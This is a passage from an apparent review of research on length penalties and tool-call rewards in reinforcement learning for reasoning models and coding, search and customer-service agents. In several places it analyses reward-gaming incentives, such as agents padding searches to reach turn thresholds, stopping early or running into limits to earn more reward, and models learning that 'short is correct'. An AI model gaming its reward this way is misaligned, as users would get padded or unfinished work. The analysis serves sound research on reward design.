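The discount reduced token use by 13 to 43 percent. The GSM8K and MATH results are the most reliable because they average three training runs, and accuracy on those tests changed by at most 0.3 points. The large gains on AMC 2023 deserve less weight because that test has only 40 questions, so a ten-point difference amounts to four questions.

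The equal accuracy partly reflects how Ayoub and colleagues chose which results to report. They tried several discounts, kept those whose training accuracy was at least as high as without a discount, and reported the one with the shortest answers. They didn't use test scores to choose, so the table is good evidence that a harmless discount exists and that training accuracy can help find it, but not that an arbitrary discount would be harmless. They also gave the discounted runs more attempts per question where necessary, so that both kinds of run learned from a similar number of tokens.

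As noted earlier, heavier discounts could lower accuracy in a separate GSM8K experiment with Qwen3 1.7B. Accuracy on GSM8K also fell by 0.5 to 1 point when Ayoub and colleagues discounted the final answer as well as the reasoning, because the model sometimes left out formatting that the checker needed or dropped zeros from long numbers.

### Comparing formulas on long reasoning

Reasoning models write much more, so a length-based reward can cut more text. Li and colleagues compared several rewards on the 1.5B model after 800 training steps.

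| Reward | AIME 2024 score | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500 score | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no length term | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Truncation at 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Truncation at 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Sigmoid penalty, α = 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Sigmoid penalty, α = 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
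| GR³ | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

Truncation mainly lowered scores on AIME, the harder test. With α = 0.2, the sigmoid penalty lowered the score on MATH500, the easier test, by 26.7 points without lowering the AIME score. In one example, the model was asked to rotate 7 + 2i by 90 degrees. It wrote a single line of arithmetic and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

Making the sigmoid penalty twenty times weaker barely changed the length of MATH500 answers, as expected if GRPO's normalisation cancels the penalty weight α on questions the model always gets right. Li and colleagues tested the rival formulas in their own setup, which uses this normalisation. Arora and Zanette leave it out, and without it the same 1.5B model gained accuracy in the runs by Li, Bai and colleagues. The collapse on MATH500 is therefore much stronger evidence against combining the sigmoid penalty with GRPO than against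 the method Arora and Zanette proposed.

The same caution applies to the min-max term from Kimi k1.5. Li and colleagues tried it, but training collapsed and they left out the results. They attribute the collapse to the term's additive penalty, which also affects wrong answers. Moonshot's original method doesn't divide by the standard deviation either, so this run didn't reproduce the training Moonshot describes.

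GR³ also used fewer tokens than ordinary GRPO on programming problems, though it no longer beat GRPO in accuracy for the 7B model. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, GR³ scored 41.6 with 7,504 tokens and GRPO scored 42.4 with 10,956. On MultiPL-E, which tests coding in several programming languages, GR³ scored 70.9 with 2,127 tokens and GRPO scored 71.1 with 4,794.

### Accuracy can recover after answers shorten

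In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used about 200,000 GPU hours to study how such training progresses. They trained the 1.5B model on DeepScaleR with four rewards: truncation, the min-max term and two versions of LASER. All four runs went through two stages.

In the first stage, called *length adaptation*, the average answer shrank quickly from about 6,000 tokens to about 2,000. In the second, *reasoning refinement*, length levelled off while accuracy kept changing, and in the better runs it recovered. A researcher who stops training after the first stage could therefore blame a reward formula for a drop in accuracy that more training would have reversed.

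The ranking of the rewards also depended on the token limit at test time. At 2,000 tokens, the aggressive min-max term did best. At 32,000, it led to what Wu, Xu and colleagues call reasoning collapse, while accuracy under LASER dipped and then recovered.

A length penalty can raise a model's score under a strict token limit even if the model solves fewer problems when given more tokens. Suppose one model solves 80 percent of a set of problems but always needs 3,000 tokens, and another solves 50 percent with 1,500. At a limit of 2,000 tokens, the first scores 0 percent and the second 50 percent. At 32,000 tokens, the first is 30 percentage points ahead. Testing at a single limit can therefore make a penalty look better or worse than it will be for users with a different limit.

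Although Wu, Xu and colleagues trained only on mathematics, the rewards had similar effects on LiveCodeBench. This is useful if the model has learned to leave out padding in general. But a developer who trains on easy mathematics may also shorten answers in fields where the model needed the extra text.

### How answers collapse

To find out which training questions cause problems, Wu, Xu and colleagues split DeepScaleR into easy questions, which the model solved in more than half of eight attempts, and hard questions, which made up the rest. They then trained a separate model on each set. With the hard questions, answers became drastically shorter and accuracy fell on several tests. Training on the easy questions was stable, and that model did about as well on AIME 2025 as one trained on the full set.

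Wu, Xu and colleagues say that a length penalty on wrong answers comes to dominate the learning signal on hard questions. But they used truncation in this experiment, which gives every wrong answer zero regardless of length, so such a penalty can't be the direct cause. They also offer a better explanation, that successes are rare and GRPO magnifies them. When one answer in a group of four succeeds, it gets an advantage of 1.73, compared with 0.58 for each success when three of the four succeed. Only answers within 4,000 tokens can count as successes, so the few answers that the model learns most from on hard questions are also likely to be unusually short.

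In a second experiment, the researchers excluded some kinds of attempts from training. They gave a reward of 1 to correct answers of at most 4,000 tokens and 0 to all other attempts they kept.

| Attempts used in training | Result |
|---|---|
| All | Answers shortened without a collapse |
| Right answers only, short and long | Length collapsed after about 400 steps |
| Short right answers and long wrong ones | Length collapsed in a similar way |
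| Short right answers and short wrong ones | After about 200 steps, the model began to write overlong answers, nearly all of them wrong |
| All except long right answers | Answers were slightly longer and more accurate |

In both runs that collapsed, every rewarded answer was short and every unrewarded answer was long. The model could therefore raise its reward by writing less, whether or not its answers were right. Wu, Xu and colleagues call this the "short is correct" trap. Short wrong answers break the link between length and reward because they are short but earn nothing. Excluding all the long answers caused the opposite problem, since nothing then discouraged the model from exceeding the limit.

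Stopping every attempt at 4,000 tokens during training gave the best balance of length and accuracy. When the researchers instead allowed up to 16,000 tokens and penalized correct answers longer than 4,000, the unrewarded attempts averaged about 6,000 tokens. Stopping at 4,000 brought rewarded and unrewarded attempts closer in length, so length predicted the reward less reliably.

A developer may be able to see a collapse during training by tracking accuracy separately from reward. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues, who proposed LASER, trained a model with the sigmoid penalty, training accuracy initially fell while total reward rose, so the model would have appeared to be improving to anyone tracking only total reward.

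Length can also fall for reasons other than the reward. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* describes preliminary runs to set the batch size. In one setup, Qwen3-1.7B-Base sampled answers to 512 questions at a time and was then trained on them in many small updates. The answers grew shorter, and scores fell on MATH500 and AIME 2024. When the model instead sampled answers to 64 questions at a time, with one update per batch, length grew steadily and scores stayed stable. The likely cause of the decline is that earlier updates had changed the model so much that later ones trained it on answers it would no longer have written.

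### Whether the optimiser matters more than the formula

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that researchers have paid too much attention to penalty formulas. They used plain truncation at 4,000 tokens and changed other parts of the training method. With GRPO, the 7B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling as its answers got shorter. When they normalised advantages across the whole batch instead of within each group, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3 percent higher than with GRPO at a similar length.

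They then made two more changes:

- They raised the limit on how much a single update can increase a token's probability. The old limit mostly affected rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning.
- They discarded questions on which all 16 attempts got the same reward. At the start of training, every attempt failed or ran over the limit on nearly half the questions. Later, every attempt succeeded on about 40 percent of them, and without this filter the model settled at about 2,000 tokens even though it could use 4,000.

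With all three changes, the 7B model's average length over five mathematics tests fell from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, while its average accuracy rose from 68.0 to 69.7. The 1.5B model's average length fell from 10,499 tokens to 2,466, and its accuracy rose from 51.7 to 56.7. Both comparisons are with the original models, so they don't show how much accuracy the same training would have added without a limit.

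Results from other groups support part of the argument. The table compares three versions of the 1.5B model, all trained with truncation at about 4,000 tokens. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested the first version, and Li and colleagues tested the other two.

| Training method | AIME 2024, before → after | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH500, before → after | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Liu, Zhou and colleagues | 28.9 → 19.2 | 2,481 | 83.9 → 77.7 | 1,054 |
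| GRPO, Li and colleagues | 30.0 → 32.5 | 3,419 | 83.9 → 86.5 | 1,438 |
| DLER | 30.0 → 34.3 | 3,839 | 83.9 → 87.2 | 1,783 |

With nearly the same penalty, accuracy on AIME fell by almost ten points in one run and rose by more than four in another, so something other than the formula clearly matters a great deal. DLER's changes to the optimiser are not the only factor, because Li and colleagues came within two points of DLER using GRPO and 800 steps of training. Longer training could explain much of the difference between the two GRPO runs, since accuracy can recover late in training.

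Liu, Dong and colleagues tested whether the choice of formula still matters under their method by training the 7B model with truncation, a cosine-shaped penalty, L1-Max and LASER's bonus. The formulas produced different trade-offs between accuracy and brevity, but none was better on both. Truncation also needed the least computation in training, since the system can stop generating at the limit. However, all four formulas use a fixed target length, so this result is weak evidence about formulas such as GR³ that compare an answer with others to the same question.

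In tests by Li and colleagues on AIME 2024, the 7B model trained with GR³ scored 60.1 with 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1 with 11,079 tokens for ordinary GRPO and 49.5 with 3,272 tokens for DLER. GR³ would therefore suit a developer who mainly wants accuracy, and DLER one who needs an answer within 4,000 tokens.

Liu, Dong and colleagues report that DLER preserved the 7B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 (55.6 percent, compared with 55.4 for the original), whereas Li and colleagues found a drop from 52.4 to 49.5 percent. Chance could account for much of the disagreement, because with 30 questions and 16 attempts at each, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of up to 2.3 points.

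Published gains can also be hard to reproduce with a released model. Liu, Zhou and colleagues first reported that LASER's adaptive versions raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by 6.1 points with 63 percent fewer tokens. They later revised these figures to 5.3 points and 64 percent. Two other groups tested a released 1.5B LASER model and found gains of only 0.1 and 0.8 points, though it still used 52 to 65 percent fewer tokens than the original model. The larger reported gain may come from a model with different settings.

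### Why accuracy peaks at a middle length

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length* varied the strength of several length penalties while keeping the rest of training the same. The clearest result was for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best model trained with a length penalty scored 24.7 percent with about 6,600 tokens, while the model trained without one scored 19.5 percent with more than 12,000. Models trained with very strong penalties also scored below the best model, so accuracy was highest at intermediate penalty strengths.

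But in this study, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota also found the pattern mentioned in the first section, where a model's most common answer keeps improving with length after single attempts have stopped improving.

Longer reasoning can help a model find the right answer while making its individual attempts less consistent.

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, right attempts | 95 | 80 |
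| Question 2, right attempts | 95 | 80 |
| Question 3, right attempts | 20 | 40 |
| Most common answer to question 3 | The same wrong answer, 70 times | The right answer, 40 times |
| Average accuracy of one attempt | 70% | 67% |
| Questions where the most common answer is right | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On question 3, the long-reasoning model gives many different wrong answers, but it gives the right answer more often than any one of them. Taking the model's most common answer to each question gets all three right. But a user who asks each question only once does slightly worse than with the short-reasoning model, because the long-reasoning model is less consistent on questions 1 and 2, and this outweighs its improvement on question 3.

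Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota call the share of attempts that don't give the most common answer *mode leakage*. In the example, it rises from 13 to 33 percent. In three of the four main settings, leakage was high for very short reasoning, lowest near the length with the best accuracy, and high again for long reasoning. Very short reasoning ends before the model settles on an answer, while long reasoning usually reaches the right one but gives the model more chances to move away from it.

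Two checks on the 1.5B model make simpler explanations less likely. Doubling the test limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens didn't remove the peak, so long answers weren't failing just because they hit the limit. Giving each method the same amount of training time didn't remove it either, even though models with shorter answers then completed more training steps.

On AIME 2025, however, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, accuracy kept rising with length instead of peaking, from 27.4 to 35.6 percent for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3 to 21.5 percent for Qwen3-4B-Base. The best length for this test is probably longer than the longest answers in those runs. A length penalty that removes unnecessary text on one test can therefore remove useful reasoning on a harder one.

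### Alternating between short and long limits

If accuracy recovers after compression, a developer can compress a model's reasoning, raise the token limit again and repeat. *SIRI* (Wen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested this by smoothly lowering the training limit from 16,384 tokens to 8,192 and raising it back, over three cycles of 640 steps.

After each compression, the 1.5B model was more accurate and used fewer tokens than after the previous one. On AIME 2024, it scored 33.3, then 38.1, then 40.4 percent, while its average answer shortened from 8,065 tokens to 7,266 and then 7,093. After the last expansion, it scored 43.6 percent with an average of 10,049 tokens.

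Most of this gain came from reinforcement learning in general. Wen, Bai and colleagues also trained a control model with one period at the short limit followed by one at the long limit, and it reached 42.8 percent with 10,453 tokens. For the 7B model, the control scored slightly higher than SIRI on AIME 2024 (57.6 compared with 57.1) but much lower on AIME 2025 (40.8 compared with 45.4). The compressed models are stronger evidence for the method. On AIME 2024, the compressed 1.5B model scored only 3.2 points lower than the expanded model and used 29 percent fewer tokens.

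Compression had to be gradual. Accuracy fell sharply during compression with cycles of 320 or 480 steps, but only mildly with a 640-step cycle. The length of the model's responses also lagged 100 to 200 steps behind the limit, so a short cycle starts to relax the limit before the model has finished adapting to it.

### Difficulty, penalty strength and the budget at test time

Across these experiments, models needed enough successful attempts to learn from. When Wu, Xu and colleagues sampled 24 attempts per question instead of 8, answers on mathematics shortened sooner and accuracy recovered faster, but the change made little difference on code. DLER's filter serves a similar purpose by removing questions the model never solves.

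Shortening answers is safest on questions that the model already solves reliably. The method in *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) shortens only the longest answers, and only when every attempt at the question succeeded. It cut tokens on AIME 2024 by 78 percent and raised accuracy above the original model's. Shortening answers further can still reduce accuracy on hard tests. When Liu, Dong and colleagues lowered the limit to 2,000 tokens for questions that the 7B model usually solved, average length fell by another 10 percent, but the AIME 2024 score dropped from 55.6 to 53.9.

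Penalty strength has a similar point of diminishing returns. With α = 1, GR³ made answers much shorter, but accuracy improved less. Lowering α to 0.33 restored most of the improvement, and lowering it further made answers longer with no consistent gain. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota found that the best strength differs between models and between formulas, so a value that works in one study is only a starting point in another. Li, Ma and colleagues, in *LEASH*, address this by adjusting the penalty during training. A single run may not be enough to judge a setting, since one of Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota's penalized runs failed at first but finished normally when repeated.

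Whether a shorter answer is better also depends on what the user does with the time saved. Liu, Dong and colleagues measured how long it took to generate several answers to an AIME question in parallel, and counted the question as solved if any answer was right. The original 7B model solved 83.3 percent of the questions with 16 attempts each, in 221 seconds per question. The compressed model, DLER, matched that in 85 seconds because its answers were short and generated in parallel, but it needed 256 attempts. At the average lengths they report, that is about 830,000 tokens per question, roughly four times the original model's 210,000.

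This way of scoring also requires a way to recognise the right answer among 256 candidates. A program can do that for some coding problems, but a user with an ordinary question usually can't. Taking the most common answer needs no checker, and Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota found that longer reasoning helps with this method. Their comparison doesn't adjust for the extra tokens the longer-reasoning model uses, so it doesn't show whether a vote over many short attempts would be more accurate than a vote over fewer long ones using the same total number of tokens.

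### Larger models and the range of solved problems

Wu, Xu and colleagues applied their preferred settings to six Qwen3 models with up to 30 billion parameters. They used easy questions, 24 attempts per question and a limit suited to each model, then tested on AIME 2025. The last two columns show the share of questions each model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Qwen3 model | Tokens, before → after | Average accuracy, before → after | Solved in eight attempts, before | Solved in eight attempts, after |
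|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 14,900 → 8,900 | 13.3 → 24.6 | 26.7 | 36.7 |
| 1.7B | 17,700 → 11,200 | 35.0 → 38.8 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 4B Instruct | 9,100 → 4,800 | 45.4 → 46.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| 4B Thinking | 20,900 → 16,000 | 75.8 → 76.3 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| 8B | 17,900 → 12,800 | 65.8 → 67.1 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| 30B Instruct | 6,900 → 5,100 | 60.8 → 60.8 | 83.3 | 76.7 |

Average accuracy stayed steady in every case, with 23 to 47 percent fewer tokens. But the three models that started with the highest average accuracy each solved one or two fewer distinct questions afterwards. This difference could be chance, but it is worth tracking because a model can keep its average by becoming more reliable on familiar problems while no longer solving hard ones that it used to solve occasionally.

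The training data may also limit how much accuracy a strong model keeps. When Liu, Dong and colleagues trained Nemotron-8B, an NVIDIA model that already scored 66.4 on AIME 2024, its average response length fell by 54 percent, but its AIME score dropped to 63.5. They suspect that public training problems were too easy for it. They recovered the loss by applying only the largest quarter of the weight changes to the original model, scaled to 70 percent of their size. The merged model scored 66.7 and still used 46 percent fewer tokens than the original.

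### What checkable answers can't show

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, it is unusually clear which text a length-based reward should discourage, because anything the model writes after finding the answer can't raise the score. In a research summary or an explanation for a beginner, however, the user may want some of the extra text.

In their one test outside this setting, Li and colleagues trained chat models with rewards from a model that predicts human preferences. On Arena-Hard-Auto, where an AI judge compares answers, Qwen3-8B improved from 77.2 to 90.6 with ordinary GRPO, but its answers doubled in length to 2,343 tokens. With GR³, it scored 92.8 and its answers stayed almost the same length as before training, at 1,178 tokens. This suggests much of the extra text was padding. But the penalty was about 250 times weaker than in mathematics (α = 0.00133), and an AI judge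 may not notice when an answer leaves out something a particular reader needed.

These tests also count every mistake equally, whether the question is an easy sum or a hard proof exercise. In practical work, missing an error in a drug dose can matter more than saving hundreds of tokens. If a check prevents one error in every 500 answers, removing it would lower the expected MATH500 score by only 0.2 points, too little for any of these experiments to detect.

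Finally, the model in these experiments already has all the information it will get. Extra reasoning can reorganise what is in the prompt and what the model learned in training, but it can't look up a missing fact or find out whether a file exists. So even though models can often remove half their reasoning without losing accuracy, developers can't infer from this how many searches or tests an agent can skip.

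## Experiments on agents that use tools

When an agent uses tools, a step can bring in new information, so a penalty on steps can reduce the information the agent gathers as well as the text it writes.

Suppose a coding agent has a 30 percent chance of fixing a bug if it guesses which file to change, and an 80 percent chance if it reads three files first. If a fix earns a reward of 1, the three reads together raise the expected reward by 0.5, so a penalty of 0.01 per step hardly matters. A fourth read that raises the chance to 80.5 percent adds only 0.005, so the same penalty would rightly discourage it. But the agent can't be sure how much a read will help until it has seen the file.

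Stopping early is also riskier for agents that use tools. Many systems end an attempt as soon as the model sends a message without a tool call, then grade whatever work exists. A model that cuts its reasoning short may still give the right numerical answer, but a half-finished change to a program usually fails its tests.

A penalty on the number of calls also weights every call equally, although calls differ in running time, cost and risk. Reading a file takes a fraction of a second, while running a large test suite can take minutes. An unnecessary lookup wastes a little money, but an unnecessary cancellation loses a customer's booking.

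### Rewarding completion and economy together

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, trained two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on tasks made up of several sub-tasks. Each sub-task has a known answer, so a program can count how many the agent solves. If the agent solves s of n sub-tasks in c tool calls, its completion score is s/n and its economy score is s/c. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, known as an F1 score, which simplifies to

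reward = 2s / (n + c).

The table compares this reward with its two halves for a task with four sub-tasks.

| Attempt | Completion only | Economy only | F1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four solved in 4 calls | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four solved in 8 calls | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Four solved in 20 calls | 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Three solved in 3 calls | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Two solved in 2 calls | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
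| One solved in 1 call | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 |

Solving all four sub-tasks in eight calls earns the same reward as solving two in two calls. These outcomes should not score equally when the user needs the whole task done, such as booking both a flight and a hotel for a trip.

Under this formula, when the current score is F, solving one more sub-task raises the reward only if it takes fewer than 2/F further calls. An agent that has solved one sub-task in one call can use up to four calls on the next and still raise its reward. After solving three in three calls, it can use only two on the last sub-task, so an agent that expects to need three calls gets a higher reward by stopping.

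Tian and colleagues tested the two halves of the reward separately, keeping the starting model, data and training settings the same. When they rewarded only completion, the number of turns rose sharply until training collapsed. This is an extreme case of length inflation, since the reward doesn't penalize extra calls and they occasionally solve another sub-task. When they rewarded only economy, the number of turns dropped sharply and training collapsed later. This result is also consistent with the table, because solving one sub-task in one call already earns the maximum reward. With the F1 reward, training stayed stable.

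This is good evidence that an agent needs some reward for finishing and some penalty for tool calls. It is weaker evidence for the F1 formula, because both alternatives are extremes. A full reward for completion with a small gated penalty might have worked as well or better.

The F1 reward didn't make the finished agents much more efficient. On a multi-turn test of tool use from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, reinforcement learning raised the 14B model's accuracy from 48.5 to 58.1 percent and the 32B model's from 52.1 to 64.3 percent. Both models took about 3.1 steps per sub-task before and after this training. The number of tokens per sub-task, which doesn't affect the reward, rose by 31 percent for the smaller model and 68 percent for the larger one.

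The agent also needs chances to make bad tool calls during training. Tian and colleagues added tools that no sub-task required, some with functions similar to those of the right tools. Agents trained without these distractors performed worst, and agents trained with randomly chosen ones did better, but not as well as those trained with the full method. If every available tool is useful, penalizing calls teaches the agent little about which ones to avoid.

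### Charging only successful attempts

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to fix bugs and add features in real software repositories. Their length penalty applies only to attempts that pass the tests and finish within the limits. If the agent writes n tokens and the free allowance is N, the reward is 1 up to N tokens and

1 − α × ln(n/N)

beyond that, where ln is the natural logarithm. The count includes reasoning, messages and tool calls, but not the text that tools return.

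A logarithmic penalty reduces the reward by the same amount each time the length doubles. If the allowance is 10,000 tokens and α is 0.2 (values chosen for illustration), a success with 20,000 tokens earns 0.86, one with 40,000 earns 0.72, and one with 80,000 earns 0.58. A linear penalty that also gave 0.86 at 20,000 tokens would leave only 0.03 at 80,000. The logarithmic penalty therefore reduces the reward less for hard tasks that need long attempts.

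An agent can also fix the bug and then keep working until it hits a limit on turns, tokens or time. Such an attempt earns 0.5, and every failure earns 0. The half reward encourages the agent to stop when it has finished, but only if α is small enough. In the example, an agent that fixes the bug and stops earns less than 0.5 beyond about 122,000 tokens, so it could earn more by running into a limit. With α = 0.5, this would happen beyond about 27,000 tokens.

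Before applying the length penalty, Kim and colleagues discard groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. This avoids the problem described earlier, where GRPO's normalisation turns a tiny length penalty into a full-strength signal. Suppose four of eight attempts fail, two succeed within the allowance and two succeed with 20,000 tokens. The advantages are then −0.99 for the failures, +1.14 for the short successes and +0.85 for the long ones, so training still encourages every success.

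Tian and colleagues also discard groups in which every attempt earns the same reward, but their F1 reward differs between attempts whenever the number of calls does. If every attempt solves all four sub-tasks, half in four calls and half in five, GRPO's usual normalisation gives the four-call attempts an advantage of +1 and the five-call attempts −1. A single extra call is then penalised as heavily as a failure might be in another group, even if the agent used it to confirm a result.

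### What the token penalty changed

Kim and colleagues trained their model in five rounds, each with about 300 new tasks matched to its current ability. They added the length penalty in round 3 because the model's reasoning kept getting longer, which slowed training, and because models that wrote very long attempts improved less in later rounds. They then tested each version on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues.

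| Version | Tasks solved | Tokens written per attempt | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.4% | 11,000 | 37.8 |
| After round 1 | 48.2% | 12,000 | 20.1 |
| After round 2 | 53.4% | 16,300 | 30.2 |
| After round 3 (penalty added) | 58.3% | 13,200 | 33.7 |
| After round 4 | 58.6% | 14,700 | 43.4 |
| After round 5 | 61.6% | 19,300 | 62.9 |

In round 3, the number of tokens fell by 19 percent and the solve rate rose by almost five points, but the number of steps rose by 12 percent. By round 5, the number of steps had doubled. The agent wrote about 540 tokens per step after round 2 and about 310 after round 5. A penalty on written tokens could produce this pattern, because a short command incurs only a small penalty even when the tool returns a lot of text. The model still has to read that text, so a developer who pays for tokens read as well as written may save less than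 the third column suggests.

The table can't isolate the penalty's effect, because the tasks changed in every round. In round 5, the researchers also doubled the limits on turns and context, used a stronger model to write the tasks and made the tasks harder. Their direct comparison of training with and without the penalty is a better test. In that comparison, the penalty limited the growth in tokens, and they report no noticeable loss of performance.

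The agent doesn't seem to have saved tokens by skipping tests. In matched attempts on SWE-bench Verified, the share that included a verification step rose from 53.4 percent for the original model to 94.3 percent after round 5. On the training tasks, successful attempts were 8.1 percentage points more likely than failed ones to run a test after the last edit. A gated penalty can leave such checks in place when they raise the chance of success enough to outweigh the penalty for their added length. During round 3, the agent cut its calls per training attempt from 52.2 to 38.6. General shell commands made up a smaller share of the remaining calls, and file reads and edits made up a larger share.

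Kim and colleagues classified 7 percent of the final model's failures as premature termination and 90.8 percent as gaps in reasoning. In the rarest failures, the agent found the right files but submitted an incorrect patch after step 80. In almost all of these cases, it had acknowledged that the patch was incomplete. A gated penalty does not discourage this, because a failure receives zero reward whether the agent gives up at step 80 or keeps trying until step 150.

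Length also predicted success poorly. The researchers ran the final model several times on each task. The shortest attempts solved 60.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 61.5 percent for an average attempt. On SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, the shortest attempts solved 38.0 percent, compared with 37.6 percent for an average attempt. Much of the variation in length on a given task therefore seems to make little difference to the result, which is encouraging for the use of a mild length penalty.

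### Shorter attempts without a length penalty

Some of the largest changes in length came from parts of the system other than the reward. Kim and colleagues first ran the original model in an elaborate harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. About 96 percent of its attempts hit the turn limit, often without the special action needed to submit the work. They then switched to a simpler harness with five tools, in which any message without a tool call ends the attempt. The model's solve rate rose from 8.3 to 37.2 percent with no further training. A length penalty would have been a poor remedy for the first harness, because the model already had an incentive to finish and often failed to use the submission action.

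The final model also rarely made several tool calls in one turn, although an earlier version often had. The researchers fine-tuned the final model on successful attempts, favouring those from round 2 that combined calls. The share of turns with parallel calls rose to 17.7 percent, and the average number of steps fell from 53.5 to 36.6. The 53.5 comes from a different evaluation of the final model than the 62.9 in the table. The solve rate dropped from 61.5 to 59.6 percent, a loss that a developer who cares mainly about waiting time might accept. A penalty on written tokens gives the agent little reason to combine its calls.

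Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, report an even larger drop in one example. They trained an airline customer-service agent on conversations with a simulated customer. In the example, the customer flatters the agent while asking it to cancel two reservations and change a third. The original model took 56 turns and about 27 minutes, while the trained model took 28 turns and less than 10 minutes. The trained model also got both required actions right, whereas the original got neither right.

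The training had no explicit length penalty. It rewarded each turn according to the kind of tool call it contained. The first version of these rewards, which backfired, gave 1 for a call that matched the reference solution, 0.3 for a call that only read information, and 0.1 for other calls that changed the database. The researchers checked how often each kind of call appeared in successful and failed attempts. Read-only calls were equally common in both, so they lowered that reward to 0. Other database changes were more common in failures, so they lowered that reward to −0.1.

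| Training | 4B model, tasks passed | 30B model, tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| Final outcome only, credit normalised by turn | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| First version of the turn rewards | 57.3% | 54.0% |
| Calibrated turn rewards | 66.7% | 69.5% |

The calibrated rewards did best, but for the larger model, they beat rewarding only the outcome by three of 200 test conversations. The learning rate and the amount of training also differed between runs. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70 percent of the gap between 68.0 and 54.0 to the learning rate.

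The method somewhat favors shorter attempts, though indirectly, because it discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per turn, much as Kimi-Researcher's decay rule does. But a single example can't show how much of the halving came from this discount. The original model was failing, and much of its attempt was repeated summaries that led to no correct action. An agent that learns which action to take will often finish sooner, even if nothing rewards speed.

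Using the calibration method to choose which calls to penalize would be risky. If every attempt looks up the customer's reservation, the lookup is equally common in successes and failures, even though no attempt could succeed without it. A reward of zero does little harm in that case, but a penalty would discourage a necessary step.

### Rewards on the number of tool calls

In *Acting Less is Reasoning More*, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply the reward for a right answer by a factor that shrinks as the number of tool calls increases, so a wrong answer earns nothing even if the agent made no calls. On question-answering tasks, they report cutting tool calls by up to about two-thirds with similar accuracy. This suggests that agents often search for facts they already know or could work out.

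They also measure *tool productivity*, the number of right answers per tool call. Like the economy half of the F1 reward, which it resembles, it can be higher for a less accurate agent. An agent that gets 80 of 100 questions right with 200 calls has a productivity of 0.4, while one that gets 60 right with 60 calls has a productivity of 1. A rise in productivity is therefore an improvement only if accuracy hasn't fallen.

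### Penalizing attempts that are too short

In *SearchArt*, Mei, Yu and colleagues (2026) penalized a web-research agent for stopping too soon as well as for searching too long. They trained Qwen3.5-27B with a reward for the right answer, another for correctly formatted tool calls, and a third that depends on the number of turns. They set the turn reward's thresholds at 10, 20, 70 and 80 percent of the 100-turn maximum.

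| Turns | Turn reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.99 |
| 5 | −0.75 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.50 |
| 20 to 70 | 1 |
| 75 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 0 |
| 90 | −0.25 |
| 100 | −1 |

Training adds a weighted turn reward whether or not the answer is right. With a weight of 0.1, a wrong answer receives 0.10 after 30 turns and −0.075 after 5, whereas a step penalty would favour the quicker failure. The weight can't go above about 0.57, or a wrong answer after 30 turns would receive more than a right answer after 5.

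Between 20 and 70 turns, the agent gains no reward by finishing sooner, so the turn reward discourages very short and very long attempts but does little to shorten ordinary ones. Mei and colleagues also train only on groups that contain both right and wrong answers, so the turn reward never determines the learning signal by itself.

Fixed thresholds suit some questions better than others. An agent that answers a question in 8 turns gets a turn reward of −0.36, and could raise it to 1 by adding 12 pointless searches. The synthetic search questions were mostly too hard for this to matter, since the trajectories collected for them ran from 20 to 149 turns. However, 21 percent of those trajectories had at least 80 turns, where the turn reward is zero or negative. Penalizing trajectories that long could discourage necessary work on the hardest questions.

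After training, the agent searched slightly more and answered more questions correctly. Its score on BrowseComp rose from 61.0 to 70.1, while its average number of turns rose from 34.1 to 37.6. The median stayed at 20 turns, but the longest tenth of attempts took about 99 turns or more, up from 81. On the Chinese version of the test, the score rose from 62.1 to 74.4 and the average number of turns from 17.2 to 18.5. An average below the 20-turn threshold suggests the agent hadn't learned to pad every easy search to reach it.

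The turn reward's contribution to these results is unclear because Mei and colleagues don't report a run without it. The comparison also includes fine-tuning on long, successful searches by stronger models, which could have taught the agent to persist. During reinforcement learning, the average number of tool calls dropped sharply and then levelled off. The researchers had added a separate penalty for redundant searches after finding that many attempts ran out of space because the agent kept repeating unproductive searches.

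### Measuring length against a reference

A designer who knows roughly how many steps a task needs can set a different target for each task. The F1 reward in *ASTRA* does this by comparing the number of calls with the number of sub-tasks. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLAR-RL*, use the length of an expert's demonstration when they train an agent to operate phone apps. Their reward for a whole attempt is

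average action score + T/N + 1 if the task succeeded,

where T is the length of the agent's attempt and N is the length of the expert's.

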